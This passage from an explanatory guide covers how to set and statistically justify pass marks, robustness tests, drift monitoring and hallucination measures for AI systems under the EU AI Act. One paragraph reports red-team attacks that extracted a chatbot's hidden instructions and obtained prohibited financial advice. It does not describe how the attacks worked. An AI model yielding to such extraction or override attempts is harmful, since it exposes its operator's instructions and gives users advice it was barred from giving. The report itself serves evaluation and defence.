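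The employer in this example doesn't bear the harm, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set it before testing starts. Their model is aviation, where experts settled on one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They also compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which implicitly means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. They are right that engineering alone cannot determine the acceptable rate.

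The accuracy level that the provider has already declared in the instructions for use is a natural minimum for later versions. It doesn't help set a pass mark for a first release, and a provider can make it easy to meet by declaring a low level.

### The Governance-as-Code formula

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, combine two of these anchors in a formula. They propose 43 automatic checks for generative AI systems, which run before each release and during use. One of them sets the pass mark for robustness:

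pass mark = max(domain floor, claimed baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the level the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is the largest decline from the baseline that the provider declares acceptable. The floor represents the state of the art and comes from a published benchmark or, later, a harmonised standard.

| | Floor | Baseline | Drop | Baseline minus drop | Pass mark |
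|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Provider claims less | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Provider tolerates a larger drop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The software checks that the measured rate is at least the pass mark and that the pass mark is at least the floor. The formula sets the pass mark to the larger of two numbers, one of which is the floor, so the second check can fail only if someone entered the pass mark by hand. The software also records all three inputs and their sources.

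Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems. One was a chatbot that gave financial advice and answered 12,000 queries a day. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy count both results as failures but give no floor, baseline or drop, so a reader can't recalculate the pass mark. With a mark of 0.85, the chatbot would have passed on prohibited advice, because 92% of the attacks failed to obtain it. If one mark applied to both results, it must have been higher than 0.92.

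The checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot, and all four that one had found in a generator of marketing texts. For the chatbot, this took 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is encouraging evidence that the checks save labour, but it comes from only two systems. Paul and Nandy did not compare the pass marks with any harm to users, so the results do not show that the pass marks were right.

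The provider still supplies the inputs, so the formula doesn't remove judgement. Paul and Nandy concede this, but reply that the formula records the judgement so that an assessor can contest it. Their reply works best for the baseline, because a provider that understates the baseline to get an easier mark should have to print the same unflattering figure in the instructions, where buyers will see it.

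No such constraint applies to the drop or the floor. A provider can lower the pass mark to the floor by declaring a large drop, and it also chooses where the floor comes from. Paul and Nandy suggest HELM, but HELM is a benchmark for comparing language models and sets no minimum score. The formula is therefore only as strict as its floor, which should come from a standard or an authority.

Even if the provider is honest, the formula has two other weaknesses. A system that scores 0.86 passes even if its documentation claims 0.90, so the provider would also have to correct the claim. The formula also doesn't account for harm, so the provider would still have to argue separately that the remaining risk is acceptable. The formula is more convincing as a check on updates than as a test for a first release.

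Independent test data can reduce a related conflict of interest. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Why a score above the mark is not proof

In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a company accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The example has no confidence bounds, although the paper recommends them elsewhere. The Governance-as-Code check has none either. If 0.18 were the share of failures in 100 tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.27, which is above the limit.

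A confidence interval shows how far luck in the choice of cases could have moved the score. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent cases, the 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A confidence interval contains the true rates under which the observed result would not be unusual. Suppose a recruitment tool finds 90% of the suitable applicants in a test and the pass mark is 85%.

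| Suitable applicants in the test | Found | 95% Wilson interval | Sensitivity of at least 85% shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 82.6–94.5% | No |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1–93.4% | Yes, barely |
| 400 | 360 | 86.7–92.6% | Yes |

Only suitable applicants count towards n, because sensitivity is calculated from them alone. If one applicant in ten is suitable, the test with 400 positive cases needs about 4,000 applications.

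The first row does not show that the tool is bad. Epstein allows for such cases by using three verdicts. A model passes if its whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. Since the provider must demonstrate compliance, it should treat "undecided" as a fail for now and collect more cases.

A provider can work out beforehand how many suitable applicants it is likely to need. A tool whose true sensitivity is 90% would pass the test with 200 suitable applicants only a little more than half the time, and the test with 400 about 86% of the time.

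The result also depends on the type of interval. For medical AI agents, *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a one-sided bound, which limits only how low the true rate might be and replaces 1.96 with about 1.64. If the recruitment tool finds 135 of 150 suitable applicants, it passes with the one-sided lower bound of 85.2% but fails with the two-sided interval, which starts at 84.2%. Both conventions are defensible, so the test plan has to state which one it uses.

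Comparing the tool with recruiters takes more cases than comparing it with a fixed mark, because the recruiters' score is an estimate too. Suppose the tool and the recruiters assess different groups of 200 suitable applicants, and each finds 90% of its group. The interval for the difference is about six percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out that the tool is more than five points worse. This is called a non-inferiority test, and the provider has to justify the five-point margin like any other pass mark.

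Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, turn the comparison with a minimum into an index:

index = (average score − minimum) / (average score − lower end of the interval)

A value above 1 means that the whole interval is above the minimum. With the Wilson intervals above, the recruitment tool scores about 0.7 with 100 positive cases and 1.5 with 400. Albertini and colleagues call a value above 2 "excellent", but the same tool would reach 3.2 with 1,600 cases and the same 90% sensitivity. The index therefore measures the strength of the evidence as much as the quality of the system.

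### Very rare errors

If a system has a true error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of less than one error in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a provider needs about 3,000 tests with no errors. If one error occurs, the provider needs about 4,700 tests in all.

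Some common methods understate uncertainty when a test finds few or no errors. Albertini and colleagues use bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and records how much the score varies. If the original test contains no errors, neither can any new sample, so the resulting interval is a single point at 100%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) warns that intervals based on a normal approximation can also be too narrow when failures are extremely rare.

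Levy and Perl apply aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate to a car's emergency braking system. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this rate would take three billion failure-free hours. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a very general bound on sampling error. Estimating a rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence requires more than two billion billion samples under that bound.

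Their method tries to avoid such numbers by assuming that a model's confidence scores follow a normal curve and estimating the failure rate from the curve's tail. On small networks it came within 1% of the exact answer, which is good but far too coarse to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. For a target that strict, test results can only be part of an argument that also relies on backups and engineering analysis. The braking example is a proof of concept and does not certify any real car.

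### Related cases, small groups and several metrics

All these calculations assume that cases are independent. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse gene-regulation data, gives each agent three attempts at every task but calculates its intervals over tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

The same problem arises if 400 applications in the recruitment test come from 100 people who each applied for four jobs. A rough correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is how strongly the results for one person resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.6, the 400 applications provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. The lower end of the interval is then about 84%, and the tool no longer passes.

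A provider must also say which cases the interval applies to. According to NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. An interval for the benchmark's own questions can be very narrow if the model gives the same answers every time. When a law protects future applicants, the provider needs an interval that applies to cases not in the test.

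**Small groups.** If the test contains only 20 suitable applicants with career breaks and the tool finds 18, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. Even if the tool finds all 20, the interval starts at 84%, so the tool cannot pass an 85% mark for this group. The test needs at least 22 such applicants for a perfect score to pass.

A finding of "no significant difference" between groups is equally weak with so few cases. Epstein compared 20 questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health with other questions in the same subject areas. Models scored 4.7 points higher on those 20, but the interval ran from 7.5 points lower to 15.2 points higher. He rightly concludes that the test does not show a difference in either direction, but this doesn't establish that the models do equally well on both sets.

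Requiring a system to pass on every metric, as the retinopathy trial did with sensitivity and specificity, makes a bad system less likely to get through by luck but also makes a good one more likely to fail. A tool with an independent 86% chance of passing each of five marks will pass all five only 47% of the time, so the provider needs a larger sample.

The opposite problem arises when a provider tests ten metrics or groups and advertises the ones that pass. If the true level is exactly at the mark in all ten and the results are independent, each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 22%. The Holm correction deals with this by holding the strongest result to a standard ten times as strict as usual, the next to a standard nine times as strict, and so on until one fails.

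### Moving the mark after the results

Epstein's benchmark shows how easily a plan can shift, and he is unusually open about it. He set a threshold of 90% before running any model, then raised it to 95% in September 2026, after seeing results, because he considered an error rate of one in ten too high for clinical rules. That argument is reasonable, but he could have made it in July, before he saw the results. He also discloses that a verdict of "models fail" would have kept his project going, and that the higher threshold made this verdict easier to reach.

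The change did not affect the verdict. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Both thresholds fall inside that interval, so the verdict is undecided under either one. Epstein estimates that it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95% if the model kept scoring 92.7%.

The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key. One of Epstein's answers came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. If two of the leader's 127 correct answers matched errors in the key, the verdict at 95% would become "fail". When a result is this close to the pass mark, rechecking the labels may be more useful than adding cases.

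A provider can make the test easier to pass without changing the stated pass mark. It can adjust the classifier's cut-off on the test data, stop collecting cases as soon as the interval lies above 85%, or test many versions and submit the best. Each of these makes the system more likely to pass by luck. The provider should choose the cut-off on separate data, decide in advance how many cases to collect and how many times to check the results along the way, and confirm that the chosen version passes on cases not used to choose it.

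### The written justification

Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to give reasons for each metric. AESIA's guide also asks them to document why they chose particular decision thresholds and how they calculated uncertainty. Its list of statistical tests is less helpful for a pass mark, because most of the tests compare models with each other and not with a fixed mark. A usable record for the recruitment tool could look like this.

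| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Use and error | Screening for office jobs; the error is rejecting a suitable applicant |
| Pass mark and reasons | Sensitivity of at least 85%; recruiters found 82% in the same test, and the provider explains why 15 wrongful rejections per 100 suitable applicants are acceptable, and who agreed |
| Anchors considered and rejected | The best recruiter's 94%, because it rests on only 50 applications |
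| Rule for passing | The two-sided 95% Wilson interval must start at 85% or higher |
| Number of cases | 400 suitable applicants, one application each; a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 86% of the time |
| Groups | The same rule for applicants with career breaks, with at least 200 suitable ones; a recruiter reviews applicants from groups too small to test |
| Reference answers | Three recruiters label each application separately; the record states how often they disagree |
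| History | Every version tested, every change to the mark or the labels, and the reason for it |

Annex IV requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. They should also date and sign the pass mark on the day they set it, because otherwise an assessor has only the provider's word that it set the mark before it knew the score.

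## Testing robustness and consistency over time

Meeting a pass mark before release shows only that a system performed well enough on one set of cases, collected under one set of conditions. Hospitals later buy new X-ray machines, their patients change, and suppliers update the models inside other companies' products. The duties of robustness and consistent performance in Article 15 of the AI Act apply to all of these changes. This section's main example is an imaginary tool that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its maker trained and tested it at a single hospital.

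### Listing the changes

In the draft third part of the 24029 series on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) require developers to specify at the outset which disturbances a system should withstand, how strong these may be, and why. Developers can identify disturbances from the system's intended use or from real data. Starting from the intended use suits the earliest stage, when there is little to observe. Real data can reveal problems that nobody imagined, so developers should add to the list during development and with every complaint after release.

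| Change | Range that the test covers | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Three named X-ray machines | Use patients who need a second scan anyway, and take it on another machine |
| New population | Adults in two other countries, including people with HIV | Collect new scans with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses |
| Noise | Exposure up to 30% too low | Darken stored scans, and compare them with some that really were underexposed |
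| Missing data | No age, or no earlier scan | Delete these fields from complete records |
| User mistakes | Image tilted by up to 10 degrees, or mirrored | Alter stored scans |
| Component failure | Image server offline, or sending only part of the file | Disconnect the server and cut files short |

The ranges tested should come from records of real use. If 99% of scans in the past year were at most 30% underexposed, 30% is a defensible limit. Beyond it the tool should refuse to answer, and the tester measures how reliably it does so. Tests outside the intended use are also worthwhile. ISO/IEC give the example of testing a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany on Austrian speakers. Users then learn what to expect in Austria, even though it remains outside the intended use.

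The draft requires testing each change separately where possible, then testing meaningful combinations. Six changes make 15 pairs, so it makes sense to start with changes that occur together, such as portable machines and patients too ill to sit up straight. Deliberate attacks legally fall under cybersecurity, and they need their own tests.

### The drop and the level

If S₀ is the score under ordinary conditions and S₁ the score under changed ones, then

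absolute drop = S₀ − S₁

relative drop = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

Suppose testers try two tools on 1,000 people with tuberculosis at the original hospital and on another 1,000 at a new one.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the original hospital | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity at the new hospital | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Absolute drop | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Relative drop | 8.7% | 2.5% |
| Patients missed at the new hospital | 160 | 220 |

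Tool B looks more robust on either measure, but A finds more patients at both hospitals. Under one of the methods in the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold fixed beforehand. With a threshold of 0.05, B would pass and A would fail, and a hospital that relied on this result would miss 60 more patients in every thousand. A maker could even pass by making its tool worse on ordinary scans, since that would reduce the drop.

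The same problem affects the ratio that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI agents. The ratio is the success rate under disturbance divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1, which gives 0.91 for A and 0.975 for B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of how capable an agent is. That suits research into reliability, but a legal test also needs to measure the level of performance.

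Tool A's eight-point drop is still informative because it suggests that the tool relies on something peculiar to the original hospital, and the drop might be larger at a third hospital. A better requirement has two parts, for example a sensitivity of at least 0.82 under every listed change and an explanation of any drop above 0.05. Tool A would meet the minimum sensitivity but its drop would need an explanation, while Tool B would fall below the minimum.

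A drop in performance is the difference between two estimates, so it is less certain than either. With 200 patients at each hospital, A's drop of eight points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 14. If the same 200 patients are instead scanned on both machines, and the tool is right only on the first machine for 18 of them and only on the second for 2, the drop is still eight points but the interval narrows to about 4 to 12. Paired scans isolate the effect of the machine, but they can't show how well the tool works on different patients.

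### What proofs, samples and field trials can establish

A formal method might prove that changing any pixels in a given scan by up to two brightness levels (out of 256) cannot alter the tool's answer. This covers more images than anyone could test one by one. But the proof does not cover images from a new machine that makes the lungs 20 levels lighter, sharpens the ribs and crops the edges, or images of patients with other diseases. AESIA (2025) similarly notes in its robustness guide that such local guarantees do not extend to other samples. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same. If the tool wrongly cleared the original scan, it will wrongly clear all the near-copies too.

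Proof is more useful when the input is a few numbers with known limits. For example, a developer might be able to prove that an insulin pump's controller stays within the maximum dose for every glucose reading in the sensor's range, which testing a sample of readings could not establish.

Statistical methods estimate how often a system fails by testing it on a sample of real or altered cases. They give no guarantee, but they can cover much more varied conditions and produce examples of failure. The estimate applies only to the kind of cases in the sample, so testing a system on a thousand artificially darkened scans from Dublin does not show how often it would fail for patients in Lagos.

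Field trials can reveal changes that testers had not listed. In the retinopathy trial, for example, briefly trained staff took poorer photographs. However, rare faults may not occur during a trial, and the result depends on which clinics take part. For the tuberculosis tool, testing on scans from several unfamiliar hospitals, followed by a trial in one or two of them, would provide much stronger evidence than any proof about changes to pixels.

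### Why the tests depend on the system

*Lost in Vagueness*, the November 2025 paper that calls for layered standards, shows how much these tests can differ even between similar systems. It compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, researchers tested resistance to deliberate manipulation. In the second, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured AUROC before and after the change, but their tests shared almost nothing else.

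Under the paper's proposal, each domain standard would catalogue likely disturbances, their causes and their remedies. A repository run by the European standards bodies would list suitable tests and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods and experience. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision, would also be tailored to particular sectors.

The reasoning is convincing, and the chest X-ray study shows how specific the catalogue would have to be. The Shenzhen data contained confirmed tuberculosis cases, while the American data recorded features associated with tuberculosis, along with other lung abnormalities. A lower AUROC could therefore reflect different patients or a different definition of a positive case. A catalogue entry that specified only "test on data from another country" would not help testers distinguish these explanations.

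The proposal contains no thresholds, and nobody has tried the framework on a real conformity assessment. Providers who contribute tests have an interest in easy ones, so someone independent would need to review the tests. The contributions would be purely informative, and following them would not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard.

### The Spanish robustness guide

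AESIA's non-binding guide is the closest thing providers have to official instructions. It describes six steps: set the requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If robustness is insufficient, the provider repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal.

Two details weaken this procedure. The guide says that developers may decide on threshold values during development, but Article 9(8) of the Act requires thresholds to be defined in advance. The guide also allows the provider to "rethink experiments" after a failure, but a provider that keeps changing the experiment until the system passes needs new test cases for the final round.

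The worked examples also combine sound ideas with unresolved problems. In one, developers test a system that classifies police complaints as true or false by randomly replacing 5% of the words in each complaint and checking whether the result changes. But a replacement could turn "he had a knife" into "he had a ladder", which might change the correct answer. Real complainants misspell words, leave out accents and use regional expressions, so tests based on those variations would be more realistic. The example also doesn't set a maximum acceptable share of changed results.

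The guide calls another check on this system a formal method. Developers build a simple function from word frequencies and compare its answers with the system's. This may well expose odd behaviour, but it doesn't prove anything about how the system behaves over any range of inputs.

Its example on missing data is a system that ranks employees for promotion. The system warns staff when it has less information than average about an employee, and offers a second ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on other employees. About half the workforce could be below average even if nothing is missing, so the warning should depend on which required fields are empty. To test the estimates, the developers could take complete records, delete fields at random, and count how many employees move into or out of the group the company promotes.

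The guide's advice on organisation is stronger. It tells providers to give deployers a dashboard of robustness metrics and a way to report faults, and to build in a safe shutdown in case nobody responds to an alert. Providers should also validate on hardware that matches what customers will use, because rounding and limited memory can change results.

### Rewordings and repeated runs

A text generator can give different answers to the same question when the user rewords it, asks it in another language, or repeats it exactly. Testers should test these one at a time.

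In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording. They tested 13 models on questions of fact and mathematics, generated paraphrases, removed those that seemed to change the meaning, and switched off random sampling. They graded every answer as correct, incorrect or, on the factual tests, not attempted.

| Model and test | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over all wordings | Questions with conflicting grades |
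|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (facts) | 16.9% | 18.3% | 39.2% |

The average does not show most of the instability because gains and losses cancel out. For the small Qwen model, using the most common grade across wordings left the proportion correct unchanged, but that grade differed from the one for the original wording on 23% of the questions.

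Some of the conflict may come from the paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed 92–98% of the time on whether both questions asked the same thing. If 2% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five, about one question in ten would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The models are also old by now, and larger models and those that reasoned at length were more consistent.

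One remedy they tried was to have the model paraphrase the question before answering. They report an improvement for six of seven models because the share of correct answers rose. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model declined to answer far less often. In most uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, the added wrong answers would do more harm than the added correct answers would do good.

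Medical systems also show this kind of instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue images. Rewording the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, but had no detectable effect on the proportion that were correct.

Results for newer general models are better, at least on loose definitions of consistency. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested the two models on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, with five rewordings per question and 30 runs per prompt, and found that the central meaning of the answers remained stable. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of 270 prompts consistently over ten runs, and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2% consistently. A prompt counted as consistent if its answers were more likely to support than to contradict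 each other, which is a weak standard for legal or medical advice. Two answers from Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS makes a website safe were both rated highly for quality, although they gave conflicting accounts of what HTTPS guarantees.

Models appear less consistent under a stricter comparison. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared repeated assessments field by field, including which passages the model cited, and found that commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did not produce the same assessment each time. It tested each model through two services. The two Gemini models returned identical text for every prompt within a day through one of their services, so a provider should test through the service that its product will use.

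The tester therefore has to define "the same answer" before counting. For a tool that advises on benefits, two letters with different wording could count as the same if they give the same decision and the same reasons, but not if they give different appeal deadlines.

For tasks with a clear pass or fail, Rabanser and colleagues propose a simple formula. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

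consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, a problem similar to the one with the two tuberculosis tools. The formula also gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average rather than 0. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

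### Other languages

When testers translate an English test set, part of the difference in scores between the two languages can come from the translation, though testers often read the difference as the model's weakness in the other language. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored multiple-choice tests in English and Spanish using several phrasings of each answer option and kept the best. On a set of science questions, this narrowed the gaps between the two languages by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

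Scoring a model on the phrasing it handles best helps to show what it knows, but real users see only the answer to the phrasing they happen to use. A Spanish test of a benefits tool is better if it uses questions that Spanish speakers wrote themselves, matched with English questions on the same rules and of similar difficulty.

### Drift and feedback after release

A fixed system can get worse because the world around it changes. AESIA separates data drift, in which the inputs change, from model drift, in which the same input comes to call for a different answer. If the tuberculosis tool starts to receive scans from older patients, that is data drift. If a new lung infection produces the same shadows as tuberculosis, the relation between image and disease has changed. (The guide's other type of degradation, a model too simple to capture the pattern, is a defect present from the start.)

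Data drift is easier for a provider to monitor than a change in the relation between image and disease. The share of scans flagged, the average brightness and the number of refusals are available the same day and often reveal data drift, but they don't measure whether the answers are right. When correct answers are missing, AESIA suggests estimating performance from the model's own confidence. If the relation between image and disease has changed, however, the confidence scores still reflect the old relation.

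Feedback from users can introduce errors. In AESIA's police example, officers enter the true answer when they find that the system has misclassified a complaint, and developers use these corrections in later training. Officers investigate the complaints that the system classifies as genuine, so they will find many false ones among them, but they will seldom discover a genuine complaint that it classified as false. The next version then learns mostly from one kind of error and may become even more likely to classify complaints as false. Nolte and colleagues call this selection bias. The remedy is the same as for the recruitment tool, so the police would have to fully investigate a random sample of the complaints classified as false.

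For systems that keep learning, the ISO/IEC draft requires tests on both old and new data. For example, a tuberculosis tool that adapts to a new machine could no longer work well on the old one, which half its hospitals may still use.

### Silent updates

A provider that builds on another company's model may not know when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The paper used only public information, so it may have missed better assurances that large customers get by contract. One hosting company, Replicate, already identifies each model version by a fingerprint computed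 from its contents, so the technology exists.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such changes happen. For more than four months, it monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, by recording every hour the probabilities each model gave to a single piece of text. The nine companies in its results table had 37 likely changes in total, a little under one per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, although the tracking was too short to rule out a change every two or three years. The method is cheap and sensitive, but it doesn't show whether any answer got worse.

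For that, the provider needs its own fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple drift statistic for two successive versions:

D = share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a human. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so D only identifies cases for the provider to inspect. D also does not detect when an answer changes from right to wrong, so *RADE* pairs it with scoring for correctness and a fresh set of unfamiliar requests.

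Some disagreement between runs is normal even without an update. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 also found that answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 2.8%, a set of 500 requests would show about 14 changes by chance, and it would be reasonable to investigate if there were 22 or more. At 7.0%, that threshold would be 47. A provider should measure this background rate for its own system by running the same version twice.

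### A monitoring rule with numbers

The ISO/IEC draft requires systems in operation to be retested regularly against the original thresholds, and more often where the risk is higher, but it gives no intervals or sample sizes. Suppose the maker of the tuberculosis tool declares a sensitivity of 90%, the pass mark is 85%, and hospitals report 200 confirmed cases a month.

If nothing has changed, the tool misses about 20 of these cases, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. The first two rows of this rule come from warning limits set two and three standard deviations above 20.

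| Signal | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| 29 to 32 misses in a month | Examines the missed scans and asks about new machines, staff or software |
| 33 or more misses in a month, or at least 29 in two months running | Warns the hospitals, stops all updates, finds the cause and repeats the release test |
| 141 or more misses out of 1,200 in half a year | Treats the declared 90% as no longer true, and corrects the tool or the instructions |
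| 156 or more misses out of 1,200 in half a year | Requires a doctor to read every scan that the tool clears, until a version passes again |

The third limit is two standard deviations above the 120 misses expected in half a year. At the fourth limit, the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity has a lower bound below 85%, so the maker can no longer show that the tool meets its pass mark.

If the tool did not change, the second signal would go off by chance in about one year out of 25. If sensitivity suddenly fell to 80%, the signal would go off in the first month about nine times out of ten. If it fell to 85%, the signal would go off within three months about three-quarters of the time. The half-yearly count is meant to catch slow declines. If sensitivity fell by half a percentage point each month, from 89.5% to 87%, at least one month would probably reach 29 misses, but the second signal would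 probably not go off. The half-yearly total would have about an even chance of reaching 141.

The monthly total of missed cases can hide a failure at one site. Suppose one of ten equal-sized hospitals replaces its machine and sensitivity there falls to 60%. That hospital now misses 8 of its 20 cases instead of 2, but the total rises only from 20 to 26. The maker should therefore also track each hospital over a longer period, and start a separate count whenever one reports new equipment.

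The rule also depends on where the 200 cases come from. If doctors order laboratory tests only for patients the tool flags, nearly every confirmed case will be one the tool found, and its sensitivity will look close to 100% even if it starts missing more cases. Some of the tests have to be independent of the tool's answer, for instance in a random sample of patients it cleared. Laboratory results can take weeks, so the daily figures on refusals and flagged scans remain useful as an early warning.

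### When a change calls for fresh testing

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition is somewhat circular for a tester, because often only a test can show whether a change has affected compliance. The practical answer is to run a short test after every change and a full test when the short test or the nature of the change gives reason for it.

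Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, mainly for general-purpose models. A marked shift in capability or in what the model refuses to do would lead to full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in responses to a large set of prompts would require new documentation. Any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the document search, would have to be disclosed even if the model itself stayed the same. Their numerical thresholds are illustrative. They recognise that developers could tune a system to a known set of prompts, which is a reason to replace some of them regularly.

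*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests automatic gates that block a new model version until it passes the deployer's own tests. This works when the supplier lets customers stay on the old version in the meantime. If the supplier updates the model silently, the deployer can only detect the change afterwards and switch to a fallback. A contract that fixes the version is therefore more useful than a sophisticated gate. Changes that the maker planned and had assessed beforehand, as in the FDA's change plans, still have to pass the tests in the plan.

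AESIA adds that documentation must be updated after a change in the operating context as well as after retraining. The tuberculosis tool, for example, may perform worse after a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. The tool itself has not changed, and it is doubtful whether the purchase counts as a modification of the AI system. The maker should list the machines it has tested in the instructions for use, and tell the hospital to run a set of known cases before relying on a different one.

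## Measuring factual error in generated text

The maker of a tuberculosis tool can count missed cases because every scan has one right answer. A hospital might also use a tool that drafts discharge letters from patients' records for a doctor to check. Two good doctors would write different letters about the same patient, and a letter can contain nineteen true statements and one wrong dose.

The usual table of true and false positives and negatives only partly fits such a letter. If each statement in it is a positive output, true statements are true positives and false ones are false positives. Facts that the letter should have contained but didn't are false negatives. True negatives would be all the false statements that the letter does not make, which can't be counted because their number is unlimited. Specificity therefore can't be calculated, and neither can any proportion correct that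 uses all four cells. Positive predictive value can still be calculated as the share of the letter's statements that are true. Sensitivity can be calculated as the share of the necessary facts that the letter includes, provided somebody has listed those facts beforehand.

### Claims and whole documents

Suppose each letter makes 20 factual claims, and each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the letters contain at least one false claim. The seller could still truthfully advertise that 98% of the tool's statements are correct. For 95% of letters to have no false claims, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

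Claims in the same letter are seldom independent, so errors can cluster in a few letters. If a hundred letters contain 20 claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false, the errors could affect anywhere from two letters to 40. The tester therefore has to count the affected letters directly and can't work out their number from the share of false claims.

Each patient takes home one letter, so the share of letters containing a falsehood is a closer measure of harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same strict unit, defining a hallucination as a plausible output containing one or more falsehoods. However, this unit counts a wrong ward name as much as a wrong dose. A better measure for the hospital is the share of letters with at least one serious falsehood, based on a list of serious errors drawn up before the test. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark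 of legal work, takes a similar approach. A document in that benchmark gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it passes every other criterion, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis.

Claim rates still help show which kinds of statement go wrong, but a tool can lower its rate by adding easy statements, without making the letter any less dangerous. If a letter has one false claim among 20 and the tool adds 20 statements that it could hardly get wrong, such as the hospital's address, the rate falls to one in 40.

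### The record, the world or an expert

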